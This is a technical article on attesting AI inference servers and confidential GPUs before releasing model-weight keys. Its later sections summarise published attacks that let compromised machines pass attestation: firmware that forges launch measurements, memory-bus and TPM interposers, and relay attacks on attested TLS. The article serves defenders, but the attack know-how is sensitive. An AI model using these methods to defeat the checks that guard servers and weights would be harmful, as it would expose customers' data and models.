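The operator can avoid this by changing the policy before changing the servers. They test the update on a separate machine, add its measurements to the policy and then update the servers a few at a time. Both versions pass attestation during the rollout. Once every server has the new version, the operator should remove the old measurements, or an intruder could reinstall the old version without failing attestation. Keylime's policy tool can generate hashes early from a package repository.

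Some packages also run scripts that change configuration files during installation, so the package doesn't contain the final hashes of those files. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* proposes an intermediate repository that supplies modified packages with configuration changes that the verifier can check.

Unplanned operating system updates can still make attestation fail, as happened to machines running Keylime in experiments that *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises. Generating policies dynamically reduced the problem. False failures are especially disruptive for AI hardware because a large system needs almost every component to work. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can cause machines worth millions to be wrongly rejected.

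### Exact hashes, approved signers and public logs

An exact-hash policy accepts a file only if its hash is on the approved list. It is the strictest choice, but somebody has to update the list for every release. This is manageable for firmware, kernels and weights, which change fairly rarely.

A signer-based policy accepts any file with a valid signature from an approved key. Linux can include file signatures in the IMA log, so new releases pass without a policy change, but so does everything else the signer has ever signed. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* notes that signatures, unlike file hashes, don't protect against downgrades or renamed files. For example, an intruder could replace a malware scanner with a renamed copy of `true`, a standard program that only reports success. The policy would accept the copy because both programs have valid signatures from the same Linux distribution.

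The forgotten shims exposed the same weakness in secure boot, which accepted them because they were signed. Keylime therefore recommends checking the boot loader against a list of current hashes during attestation.

Neither policy helps a customer who doesn't know what the approved software does. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that operators publish the programs they deploy and record them in a transparency log, a public list that the log's operator can extend but can't secretly rewrite. The log's software combines the entries into a hash tree and publishes a signed root hash. To show that a release is in a log of a million entries, it supplies about 20 hashes. The verifier combines them with the release's own hash and checks that the result equals the root hash. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

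With such a log, a verifier can refuse any software that isn't publicly recorded. This makes it much harder for an operator to give one customer a special malicious build, perhaps under pressure from a government. The log's operator could still show that customer a different list from everyone else's, so customers need to compare root hashes with one another or with independent observers.

Malware in a transparency log may go unnoticed until long after customers have used it. If a company publishes only hashes to keep its code private, outsiders can see that a new version exists but can't inspect it. To make inspection practical, the Trusted Computing Group proposes that a supplier undergo one audit that all its cloud customers can rely on.

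A mixture seems best for the example server. The customer's verifier could require exact hashes for the firmware, kernel and weights, accept system packages based on their signer and a minimum version, and require a log entry for software that the operator builds.

### Checking at boot and checking continuously

Boot measurements describe the server when it started. The server may then run for a month, during which an administrator could install a package or an intruder could start a malicious program. Checking at boot is still useful for the kernel and other components that can change only with a restart, and their measurements are easy to predict.

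Keylime can repeat the attestation while the server runs. Its agent collects quotes and IMA's file measurements, and a verifier on another machine checks them. The default interval is two seconds, according to Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation*.

Keylime's documentation demonstrates this with a harmless script that isn't in the policy. When the administrator runs the script as root, IMA adds it to the log. At the next check, the verifier finds 781 approved entries and one unknown file, and marks the machine as failed. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) measured the response on rented physical servers. Keylime could detect a violation in under a second, and the other servers cut their encrypted connections to the compromised machine within about three seconds.

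Three seconds is still long enough for a program to send out a stolen password. Continuous attestation finds a malicious program only after the program has started, so it should supplement the checks that stop unapproved code from running.

It also covers only what IMA measures. Keylime's demonstration policy for IMA measures executed programs, libraries and kernel modules, but not the scripts that Python reads or the files on overlayfs, the layered file system that many containers use. If someone copied this policy to a server that runs its model in a container, the server could pass attestation every two seconds without any of its Python packages being checked. *PRA-TLS* reports that the Keylime experiments also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA-based detection.

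Keylime's verifier normally connects to the agent, so the server has to accept incoming connections. Keylime also has a push mode, in which the agent connects to the verifier instead, which suits a rented server behind a firewall. An intruder might stop the agent, so the verifier records a failure if it hears nothing for five intervals, or ten seconds by default. Keylime still labels push mode experimental.

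Operators can also store the evidence for later. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes replaying past attestations, including under a different policy. After an attack like those on LiteLLM, an operator could add the malicious files' hashes to a blocklist and recheck the stored evidence to find which servers had loaded them, as long as IMA had measured those files.

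### What a careless policy accepts

Consider a policy that looks reasonable at first:

```
accept if
    the quote, certificate and nonce are valid, and
    the logs replay to the quoted values, and
    no log entry differs from its reference value
```

This policy accepts unknown programs, because a file with no reference value can't differ from one. It also accepts a log that lacks important measurements, perhaps because somebody switched IMA off. A better policy lists the entries that must appear and rejects any unknown entry.

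A machine with debugging enabled may also pass attestation. A debugging interface can let someone read or change a running program's memory without altering any file. Firmware may record the setting, but the verifier has to check it. By convention, most even-numbered PCRs record boot code and the odd-numbered ones record its configuration, so a policy that covers only the code could miss the debug setting. The policy should explicitly require debugging to be off.

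Outdated firmware passes attestation if its reference values are still on the list, so the policy needs a minimum version, as the firmware's own update check does.

Some mistakes come from convenience. Keylime can generate a policy from a running server, but if that server already contains malware, the policy will allow the malware. Keylime's documentation advises creating policies on an isolated machine. Operators can also exclude files that cause frequent false alarms. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* explains that IMA still measures excluded files but Keylime ignores changes to them. Excluding the whole Python package folder would stop the alarms after each update but also hide a malicious package. Someone testing with a software TPM may switch off the certificate check. If it stays off in production, an attacker's software TPM will also pass.

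Even a correct policy needs enforcement, so a failed result has to trigger an action on a machine that the intruder doesn't control, rather than only being logged. The customer's client program can refuse to connect to a machine that hasn't recently passed attestation, or the operator's other servers can cut off a machine that fails. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a protected timer that restarts a machine unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. This helps against malware that blocks updates by preventing a restart.

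The client program should also refuse to connect when it can't reach the verifier. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid attestation by blocking the client's connection to the verifier. But a broken verifier can then stop the whole service, so a large operator will probably need more than one.

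## How to attest a GPU server and release model keys to it

A confidential virtual machine (VM) prevents the host's operating system from accessing anything inside it. But a language model does almost all its arithmetic on GPUs, which sit outside the processor, so the example server's customers and anyone who supplies secret weights need evidence about both the VM and the GPUs. Suppose a company licenses a private model to the server's operator. The company sends the weights encrypted and wants to give the decryption key only to a machine from which the operator can't copy the weights.

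### Why evidence from the CPU stops short of the GPU

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are the two main technologies for confidential VMs on ordinary servers. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a temporary key that the host's software cannot read. It also hashes the VM's initial contents to produce a launch measurement, and signs a report containing it.

This protection ends at the processor and its encrypted memory, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. That is enough for disks and network cards, because the VM can encrypt data before handing it over and the device never has to read it. A GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs an unencrypted copy. In the GPU's ordinary mode, the host's administrators can read that copy over PCIe, the connection between the processor and its devices. The operator could therefore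 copy every weight out of GPU memory even if the CPU's report is valid.

The host also controls which GPU the VM gets. It could attach one with protection switched off, and the VM's launch measurement would stay the same.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for protecting models and customers' data, considers attaching an ordinary accelerator to a confidential VM and restricting access to the accelerator. The report warns that this isn't fully secure because data still crosses the connection unencrypted. A stronger option is a GPU with its own TEE, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100 generation.

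### Bringing the GPU inside the protected area

The operator first switches on the GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. As the GPU restarts, its control processors start in a fixed order and run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, including the part the driver supplies from inside the VM.

A firewall in the GPU then cuts off most of the host's access. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million positions in an H100's main register window. In ordinary mode 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are all harmless. The firewall also blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory. Data in that region is unencrypted, so its secrecy depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to probe memory inside the chip's package.

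Next, the driver and the GPU set up the encrypted link. They agree on a shared secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating hardware components, and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The H100 has 32 keys for bulk copying alone (eight copy engines, two directions and two privilege levels). The VM encrypts data and puts it in a buffer in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Each encryption uses a counter, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host sends it again.

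Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands but left some bookkeeping data exposed, including pointers that the host could change to reorder or repeat commands. They couldn't assess the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, because the relevant parts are closed source. This gap is significant because the model's data takes that path.

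A server with several GPUs also has to protect the traffic between them. Gu and colleagues' system could protect only one H100 at a time. According to NVIDIA, its newer B200 and B300 servers can encrypt the links among up to eight GPUs.

### Checking the GPU and the CPU together

NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. At each start, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and its firmware measurements, much as a DICE device does. A verifier program inside the VM then checks the GPU:

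1. It follows five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a compromised driver can't substitute another, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
2. It requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 measurement records covering firmware and configuration, and checks the signature.
3. It reads the firmware and driver versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference manifests for them.
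4. It compares the records with the manifests. If they match, the VM can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The model company can't observe this process, so it can trust the result only if it trusts the verifier program. The CPU's launch measurement provides the evidence for that trust. Alternatively, the VM can send both reports to a remote verifier, such as the one NVIDIA runs, which checks the GPU's report together with evidence from TDX or SEV-SNP.

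The verifier also has to establish that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine. Otherwise, an operator could pair a genuine confidential VM with a report from a protected GPU in another machine. One solution is for measured software in the VM to collect a report from every attached GPU, hash them all and put the result in a field of the CPU's report that the VM can fill with any data. Leaving out even one of eight GPUs could expose that GPU's share of the weights.

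Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working system from Stanford University. Before the client sends a prompt, the server must prove that it has a genuine SEV-SNP processor and H100, both in confidential mode. The client also compares the launch measurement with a hash the researchers published.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The key for the licensed model sits in a key service, which hands it over only after attestation passes. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, this works as follows:

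1. The VM creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence.
2. The VM sends the evidence to the key service through the host, which merely relays the traffic.
3. The service checks the evidence, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends back the result.
4. The VM recovers the weights' key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

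The operator can record the whole exchange without learning the model key, because the temporary private key never leaves the VM. The signature must cover the public key. Otherwise, the operator could attach their own public key to genuine evidence.

The design's key service could run in three places. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the model company's cloud administrator account could edit the release policy and fetch the key. The company could instead run the service on its own machine, but its engineers would then have to write the code that validates the evidence and get it right. The service could also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. A RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this for models that state-backed thieves might target. However, some VM-based TEEs have no persistent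 protected storage, which makes it hard to keep the key through a restart.

For the licensed model, a service on the company's own machine seems the best choice, since the operator is the party the company distrusts. The design's recommendations also include logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, the company can keep the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

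The release policy has to identify the program that will use the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that runs many containers inside one confidential VM. The containers start after the VM launches, so its launch measurement is the same whichever programs they run. If the policy checked only that measurement, any container could fetch another's key. Confidential AI therefore adds the container's identity to the check at run time, and a container with the wrong image, or the right image with different arguments, gets no key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that gives each pod, a small group of containers, its own VM, so pods don't share one.

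The model company can't take a key back after releasing it. If it later discovers a flaw in the approved software, it can refuse the next request for the key, but the decrypted weights stay in memory until somebody stops the VM, and the operator controls when that happens.

### What the combined evidence covers

Even after both reports pass, much of the software that handles a customer's request may be unmeasured.

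| Item | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The VM's initial software | The CPU hashes it at launch |
| GPU firmware and configuration | The GPU's signed records contain their hashes |
| GPU driver | The GPU's report gives a version, but the driver runs in the VM, so the VM's measurements have to cover its code |
| Containers, Python packages and CUDA libraries loaded later | Nothing, unless the operator adds further measurement |
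| GPU kernels (the programs the GPU runs, unrelated to the operating system's kernel) | Nothing about which ones run |
| Weights | Nothing by default |
| GPU memory while the model runs | Nothing about its contents |

The encrypted link protects GPU kernels from changes on the way to the GPU, but a malicious package inside the VM can still send any kernel with valid encryption.

The operator can close part of the gap by building all the packages into a read-only image and including the image's root hash in the launch measurement. TDX also has registers that software in the VM can extend after launch, much like PCRs. On SEV-SNP, a virtual TPM inside the VM can serve the same purpose. The model company can protect the weights with authenticated encryption, so that an altered file fails to decrypt. None of these measures hashes the weights again once they are in GPU memory.

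### What confidential mode costs

In July 2026, NVIDIA reported that confidential inference achieved up to 98% of unprotected performance. It tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with TDX. It served the model with SGLang, patched for confidential mode. The tests used 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with inputs of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs of 1,024 tokens.

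Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss was 4.9% for the shorter inputs and 2.8% for the longer ones, so "up to 98%" describes the better results. NVIDIA also measured the delay before the first token appears, which users notice, but unfortunately left it out of the published table.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) looked for the causes by comparing protected and unprotected runs on the same B200 server. They work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, so they have a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but they also report some very high ones.

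Much of the slowdown comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Sending one took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test program that imitated a model generating its answer one token at a time, each step needed about 181 commands and slowed from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode. The extra 12 microseconds per command account for about 2.2 of the added 3.7 milliseconds, so something else must have contributed. Asad and Grunseid then recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the processor can start with a single command, and confidential mode added only 4% to the step's time.

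Ordinary serving software can lose much more. With an unpatched version of SGLang serving an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, confidential mode cut throughput at 64 simultaneous requests from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU keeps working, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for the copy. Patches that move the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss. With the patches, a larger model lost a median of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

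Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds overhead that patches can't remove. This overhead matters most when the model reads a long prompt and gives a short answer, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt. Encryption also slows training, since the GPUs constantly exchange results.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Anonym, a Mozilla company, provide a more independent check in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented a single H100 on Google Cloud and report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as a percentage of protected throughput. As a percentage of unprotected throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Operators can still use the first pair of figures to plan how much extra hardware they would need to serve the same load.

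| Test | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300, 397-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
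| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues also found that the first token took 21.8% longer to appear with one model and 27.8% longer with the other. They didn't investigate why their performance losses were higher than NVIDIA's, so the cause could be the older GPU, the software or the smaller models. Secure Boot was off in their tests, so their figures come from a machine that a careful verifier should reject. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, found that the performance loss shrank as inputs and batches of requests grew.

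Loading the model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid report transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 without it. At those rates, copying 140 gigabytes of weights to one GPU takes 40 seconds instead of about 3. Another of their tests reached about 10 gigabytes per second, which would cut the copy to 14 seconds. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the VM takes, but NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once at startup and adds nothing to individual requests.

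The example server could realistically lose just a few per cent of its capacity if the operator uses patched software and most answers are long. It could lose a third if the operator simply turns on confidential mode in an existing installation.

### When a thousand devices must all pass

An attestation system that works well on one server can be nearly unusable on a large cluster. Suppose each healthy device passes 99.9% of the time and failures are independent. The chance that all of them pass is then 0.999 raised to the number of devices:

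8 devices: 0.999^8 = 99.2%

1,000 devices: 0.999^1,000 = 36.8%

A job that needs all 1,000 devices would therefore start on only about 37% of attempts, even with no tampering. For all of them to pass 99% of the time, each device could fail falsely only about once in 100,000 attempts.

Retrying helps if the failures are brief and random. If each healthy device gets a second attempt, its chance of failing both times is one in a million, so all 1,000 devices pass about 99.9% of the time. But some failures persist or affect many devices at once, such as those from a firmware update whose reference values aren't yet available. An outage at NVIDIA's certificate or manifest service could also stop the whole cluster from passing, unless the operator keeps recent copies of the data they supply.

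False failures also make real ones harder to recognise. Suppose an attacker has altered one device in a fleet of 10,000 and attestation catches it. With a false failure rate of one in 1,000, about ten healthy devices also fail, so only about one failure in 11 is genuine. Engineers who see that many false alarms will probably start overriding the verifier.

The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation can wrongly reject machines, but it gives no failure rates. It describes AI supercomputers with hundreds of racks and thousands of accelerators, which would sit idle if false failures were widespread. The group argues that scrapping hardware that fails attestation is justified only if nearly all failures reflect real problems, which requires every device and connection involved in attestation to work reliably.

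Operators can reduce the cost of attestation failures by handling each type differently. If a device doesn't respond, they can retry and then swap in a spare. If it returns a validly signed report with an unknown measurement, they should isolate the device and investigate. The key service should withhold the key in both cases, even if the delay is expensive.

### What outsiders can check about deployed services

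Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask whether outsiders can read the measured software's source code and whether they can confirm that the program on the server came from that source. If the build is reproducible, anyone can check the second point by compiling the source and comparing the result with the published program.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a user's device, gives outsiders the most to examine. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and records their measurements in a public log. The user's device sends a request only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. Researchers can inspect the images and run them on a Mac, but Apple has released source code for only some components. Users also have to trust Apple's hardware, since Apple designs the chips and operates the servers.

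Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential VMs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the launch measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the VM. A malicious host could have used false tables to give a fake device access to protected memory, and attestation would still have passed. Meta fixed this with a boot loader that verifies the tables' signatures. The published audit is useful evidence, but only about the version the auditors saw, so users need some way to link later versions to new reviews.

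Outsiders can check less of Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes it as closed source with no program available to inspect, so outsiders could learn little from a matching hash about what happens to a prompt. The paper proposes an open alternative built on widely available hardware.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that would let every party audit the program that handles the weights and prompts. The paper presents the work as research and development, and there is no running service to verify.

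### Which model APIs offered attested inference in 2026

None of the largest model companies seems to have made attested inference generally available through its main API by late November 2026. OpenAI came closest. On 25 November, according to the Russian trade-press report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), it announced a closed test of Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to protect business customers' prompts and the model's answers. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the technical design, price or launch date. Customers outside the test therefore can't judge what its attestation would cover.

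OpenAI's earlier privacy offer is easy to confuse with this one. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or answers after processing. It also introduces Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests without showing their contents to OpenAI's staff. The announcement doesn't mention attestation, so customers have to trust OpenAI to handle their data as it says.

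Anthropic took a different approach to misuse by requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By late November, Anthropic was testing a system that lets companies keep the data themselves. This too concerns who stores the data rather than what a server can prove.

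Hiding prompts from a provider also makes it harder for the provider to notice when someone uses the model to plan an attack. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that attested systems could run automated safety checks without routine human access to customers' data. Tetali still lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

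Cohere, a smaller model company, says in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that Model Vault Encrypted runs inference in a confidential VM and uses Intel's attestation service as the verifier. The customer can check the attestation result before sending data. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts prompts to an attested server, but it is for customers who run their own inference servers and doesn't attest Google's Gemini API. Smaller hosts such as Chutes advertise open-weight models on TDX machines with protected NVIDIA GPUs.

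These services best suit customers who worry about a curious administrator or an ordinary intruder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run. Fifteen had some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that operates the servers.

Customers should also check which machine an attestation report describes. Phala's *OpenAI* (2026), a reseller's listing for the closed model GPT-5.5, advertises a report for Phala's gateway. That report can show how the gateway handles a prompt, but it contains no measurements of the separate servers that run the model.

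## When a compromised machine passes attestation

A compromised server can sometimes produce evidence that passes every check a customer makes. Each known attack breaks an assumption that the verifier can't easily test, such as that nobody has attached a device to the server's memory, or that the evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

### Malicious boot firmware

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that customers don't have to trust the host's boot firmware or its hypervisor, the software that runs the VMs. They rely instead on a small security processor inside the chip. This processor sets up a table recording which VM owns each page of memory, and the hardware uses the table to keep the host out of confidential VMs.

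*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that malicious boot firmware could corrupt the table. The firmware configures part of the network that connects the chip's components, and it should then have those settings locked. The ETH Zurich researchers skipped the lock and redirected the security processor's writes, so the table kept whatever the attacker had put there. The security processor still finished its setup normally. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, but no physical access.

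The researchers used this to forge attestation, and the attack worked every time. They started a modified VM and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of an approved VM. The security processor then signed a report containing the approved measurement.

They also let an unmodified VM pass attestation and then switched on its debug mode, which allows the host to read and change the VM's memory. This took about two attempts and 1.6 milliseconds on average. A policy that requires debugging to be off can't catch the change, because debugging was off when the security processor signed the report. On a GPU server, the VM's memory holds the decryption key for the weights and the keys for the encrypted link to the GPU, so the host could presumably read those too.

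Schlüter and colleagues tested their own server rather than a commercial cloud, partly because they feared leaving a rented machine unable to start. Many motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would obstruct a remote intruder but not a cloud provider that designs its own boards and signs its own firmware. The researchers couldn't test Intel TDX because Intel doesn't document the equivalent checks. An earlier Google review had looked for weaknesses of this kind in TDX and found none.

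AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and gave it a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, lists fixes for four series of EPYC server processors (7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005). AMD released these fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and released fixes for some embedded versions later.

AMD also gives the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require for each series. The verifier has to read the version from AMD's certificate for the key that signs the server's reports. This key changes with the firmware version, so a server with old firmware can't sign with a key certified for the new version. In its audit of WhatsApp's AI servers, Trail of Bits found that the verifier instead relied on the version that the firmware itself reported.

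The minimum version keeps rising as researchers find more flaws. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack that tricks the same security processor into writing values chosen by the attacker. The Hacker News (2026) describes two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall. Both need control of the hypervisor, and Mior also needs control of the boot firmware. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August and planned to send server makers complete firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers probably still lack the complete fixes. In September the same outlet reported DDRop, an attack on both SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

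### Devices on the memory bus

Confidential VMs encrypt their memory, but the encrypted data travels between the processor and the memory modules over wires that someone can tap. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, demonstrated such a tap on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. The researchers placed a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module and recorded the traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

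Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always produces the same encrypted result when the same value is written to the same address, so the researchers could recognise repeated values in the recordings without decrypting them. They used these patterns to recover secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports. The machines had every update installed and attestation rated them as trusted, so requiring a minimum firmware version would not have stopped the attack.

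An attacker who has an attestation key can sign a report for a VM that doesn't exist, and doesn't need to touch the customer's server. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes a diversion attack, in which someone who holds the attestation key of any machine redirects a customer's connection to a machine they control. They could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a server in a guarded data centre. The draft's practical examples include *TEE.fail*, WireTap, which is another attack on the memory bus, and BadRAM, which got around AMD's table by making two addresses refer to the same memory.

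The stolen keys also undermine GPU attestation. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could use them to run AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can pair it with a report from a real GPU that isn't protecting the workload. In the earlier example, the company that licensed its private model would then release the key to the weights, and the operator could copy the model.

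Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media, because both regard physical attacks as outside their threat model. Software could avoid some of the telltale patterns, but a full fix would probably need new processors that encrypt the same data differently each time it is written to memory. For now, operators have to rely on locks, cameras and inspections.

### Devices between the TPM and its host

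Many servers have a separate TPM chip that receives measurements over wires on the board. Someone who puts a device on those wires can discard the true measurements and send the approved ones instead. The TPM then produces a validly signed quote containing the false values. In 2022, OSFC's *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers* put the cost of the equipment at under $30.

An attacker can also reset the TPM while the server keeps running, which returns the registers to their starting values. In the toy example of the extend rule, the attacker would reset the register to 0 and send the measurements 214, 507 and 389. The register would then reach the approved value of 836, whatever software had booted.

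*TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, addresses these attacks. The group released a draft for public comment in May, and its website lists the latest update as 10 November. According to the draft, some attacks may not need physical access, because on certain boards a programmable chip already sits between the processor and the TPM. An intruder who takes over that chip remotely could use it as an interposer.

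The draft's defence starts with a root of trust inside the processor's own package, where an interposer can't reach it:

1. The root of trust measures the early boot firmware and derives a DICE key from the measurement.
2. The firmware adds the TPM's identity to the measurements behind that key. Replacing the TPM with a decoy therefore changes the key and its certificate.
3. The firmware uses the key to open an encrypted session with the TPM and sends its measurements through it.
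4. If a command goes missing or arrives altered, the firmware gives up its key until the next restart.
5. A remote verifier checks the certificates to see which processor, firmware and TPM took part.

The early firmware makes TPM resets detectable by storing a marker in the TPM that a reset erases. Only the early firmware has the key needed to recreate the marker. TCG prefers that servers keep measurements inside the processor where possible, which removes the exposed wires.

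The main obstacle is that the processor must have a suitable root of trust, which existing servers may lack. The draft excludes several other physical attacks, including reading secrets from memory after a sudden power-off, tapping the link between two processors and opening a chip's package. It would not prevent the attack in *TEE.fail*, which recovers keys from memory traffic.

### Evidence relayed from another machine

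Genuine evidence doesn't protect a customer if it describes a different machine from the one receiving their data. Most services encrypt connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). In the handshake that opens a TLS connection, the client and server exchange random values and temporary public keys and use them to derive shared secrets. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this process.

Suppose a customer's connection reaches an attacker's machine. The attacker forwards the customer's nonce to the genuine server, receives genuine evidence and passes it back. The customer approves the evidence and sends prompts to the attacker. Preventing this relay attack requires the evidence to contain a value that ties it to the customer's connection.

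Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined designs that send the evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. All seven allowed relay attacks. The systems in the table come from their slides and from a longer account, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

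| Value that ties the evidence to the connection | Systems that use it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, in its earlier design |
| Client's separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
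| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of an IETF draft |

A nonce on its own gives no protection because the attacker can forward it. The early exporter doesn't help either, because it is calculated from the client's first message, which the attacker also receives. The server's public key is an obstacle, since the attacker needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. The analysis assumes that the private key has leaked, perhaps through a software bug or weak random numbers.

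That is a strong assumption. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a copy of the vulnerability record for Cocos AI, says that extracting the key requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. But Sardar and colleagues point out that ordinary software usually generates the key inside the VM, and that some AMD processors had a flaw that could return poor random numbers. The relay attack therefore mainly worsens another failure, the theft of the server's key, because a customer who attests the server would still not notice the theft.

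The researchers distinguish three levels of protection. At the first, the evidence is tied to the secret that the client and server derive from their temporary keys. At the second, it is tied to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and at the third, to the keys that encrypt the customer's data. Only the third is enough, because the client hasn't yet authenticated the server when the earlier keys come into use. Evidence sent during the handshake can reach the second level at most.

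The researchers reported the problem in October 2025, and the vulnerability was published in March 2026 with a severity score of 7.5. Sardar and colleagues conclude from this score that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. Comparing scores isn't very informative here, because *TEE.fail* doesn't have one. The formal results from Sardar and colleagues are stronger evidence, and other IETF participants have reproduced them.

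Cocos AI accepted the findings, acknowledging in *TLS and TEEs* that, according to the analysis, no existing product reached even the first level. The company says in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that version 0.9.0 reaches the second, and it is looking into sending evidence after the handshake. In August it disclosed two further flaws, both with scores of 9.1. One let a client accept AMD evidence in which the field tying it to the connection was empty.

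Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July, and the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype the same month. In September, another vendor, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable then. Trail of Bits had separately found that WhatsApp's servers didn't include a nonce from the client in their evidence, so someone who stole a TLS key once could keep using it.

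The IETF draft in the table was withdrawn on 23 July, but a successor also puts evidence in the handshake. *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, a post on the working group's mailing list, objects that this successor adds a message to TLS and changes how TLS derives keys. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, forbids both. It also calls for formal analysis while the standard is being written, which might catch this kind of flaw earlier.

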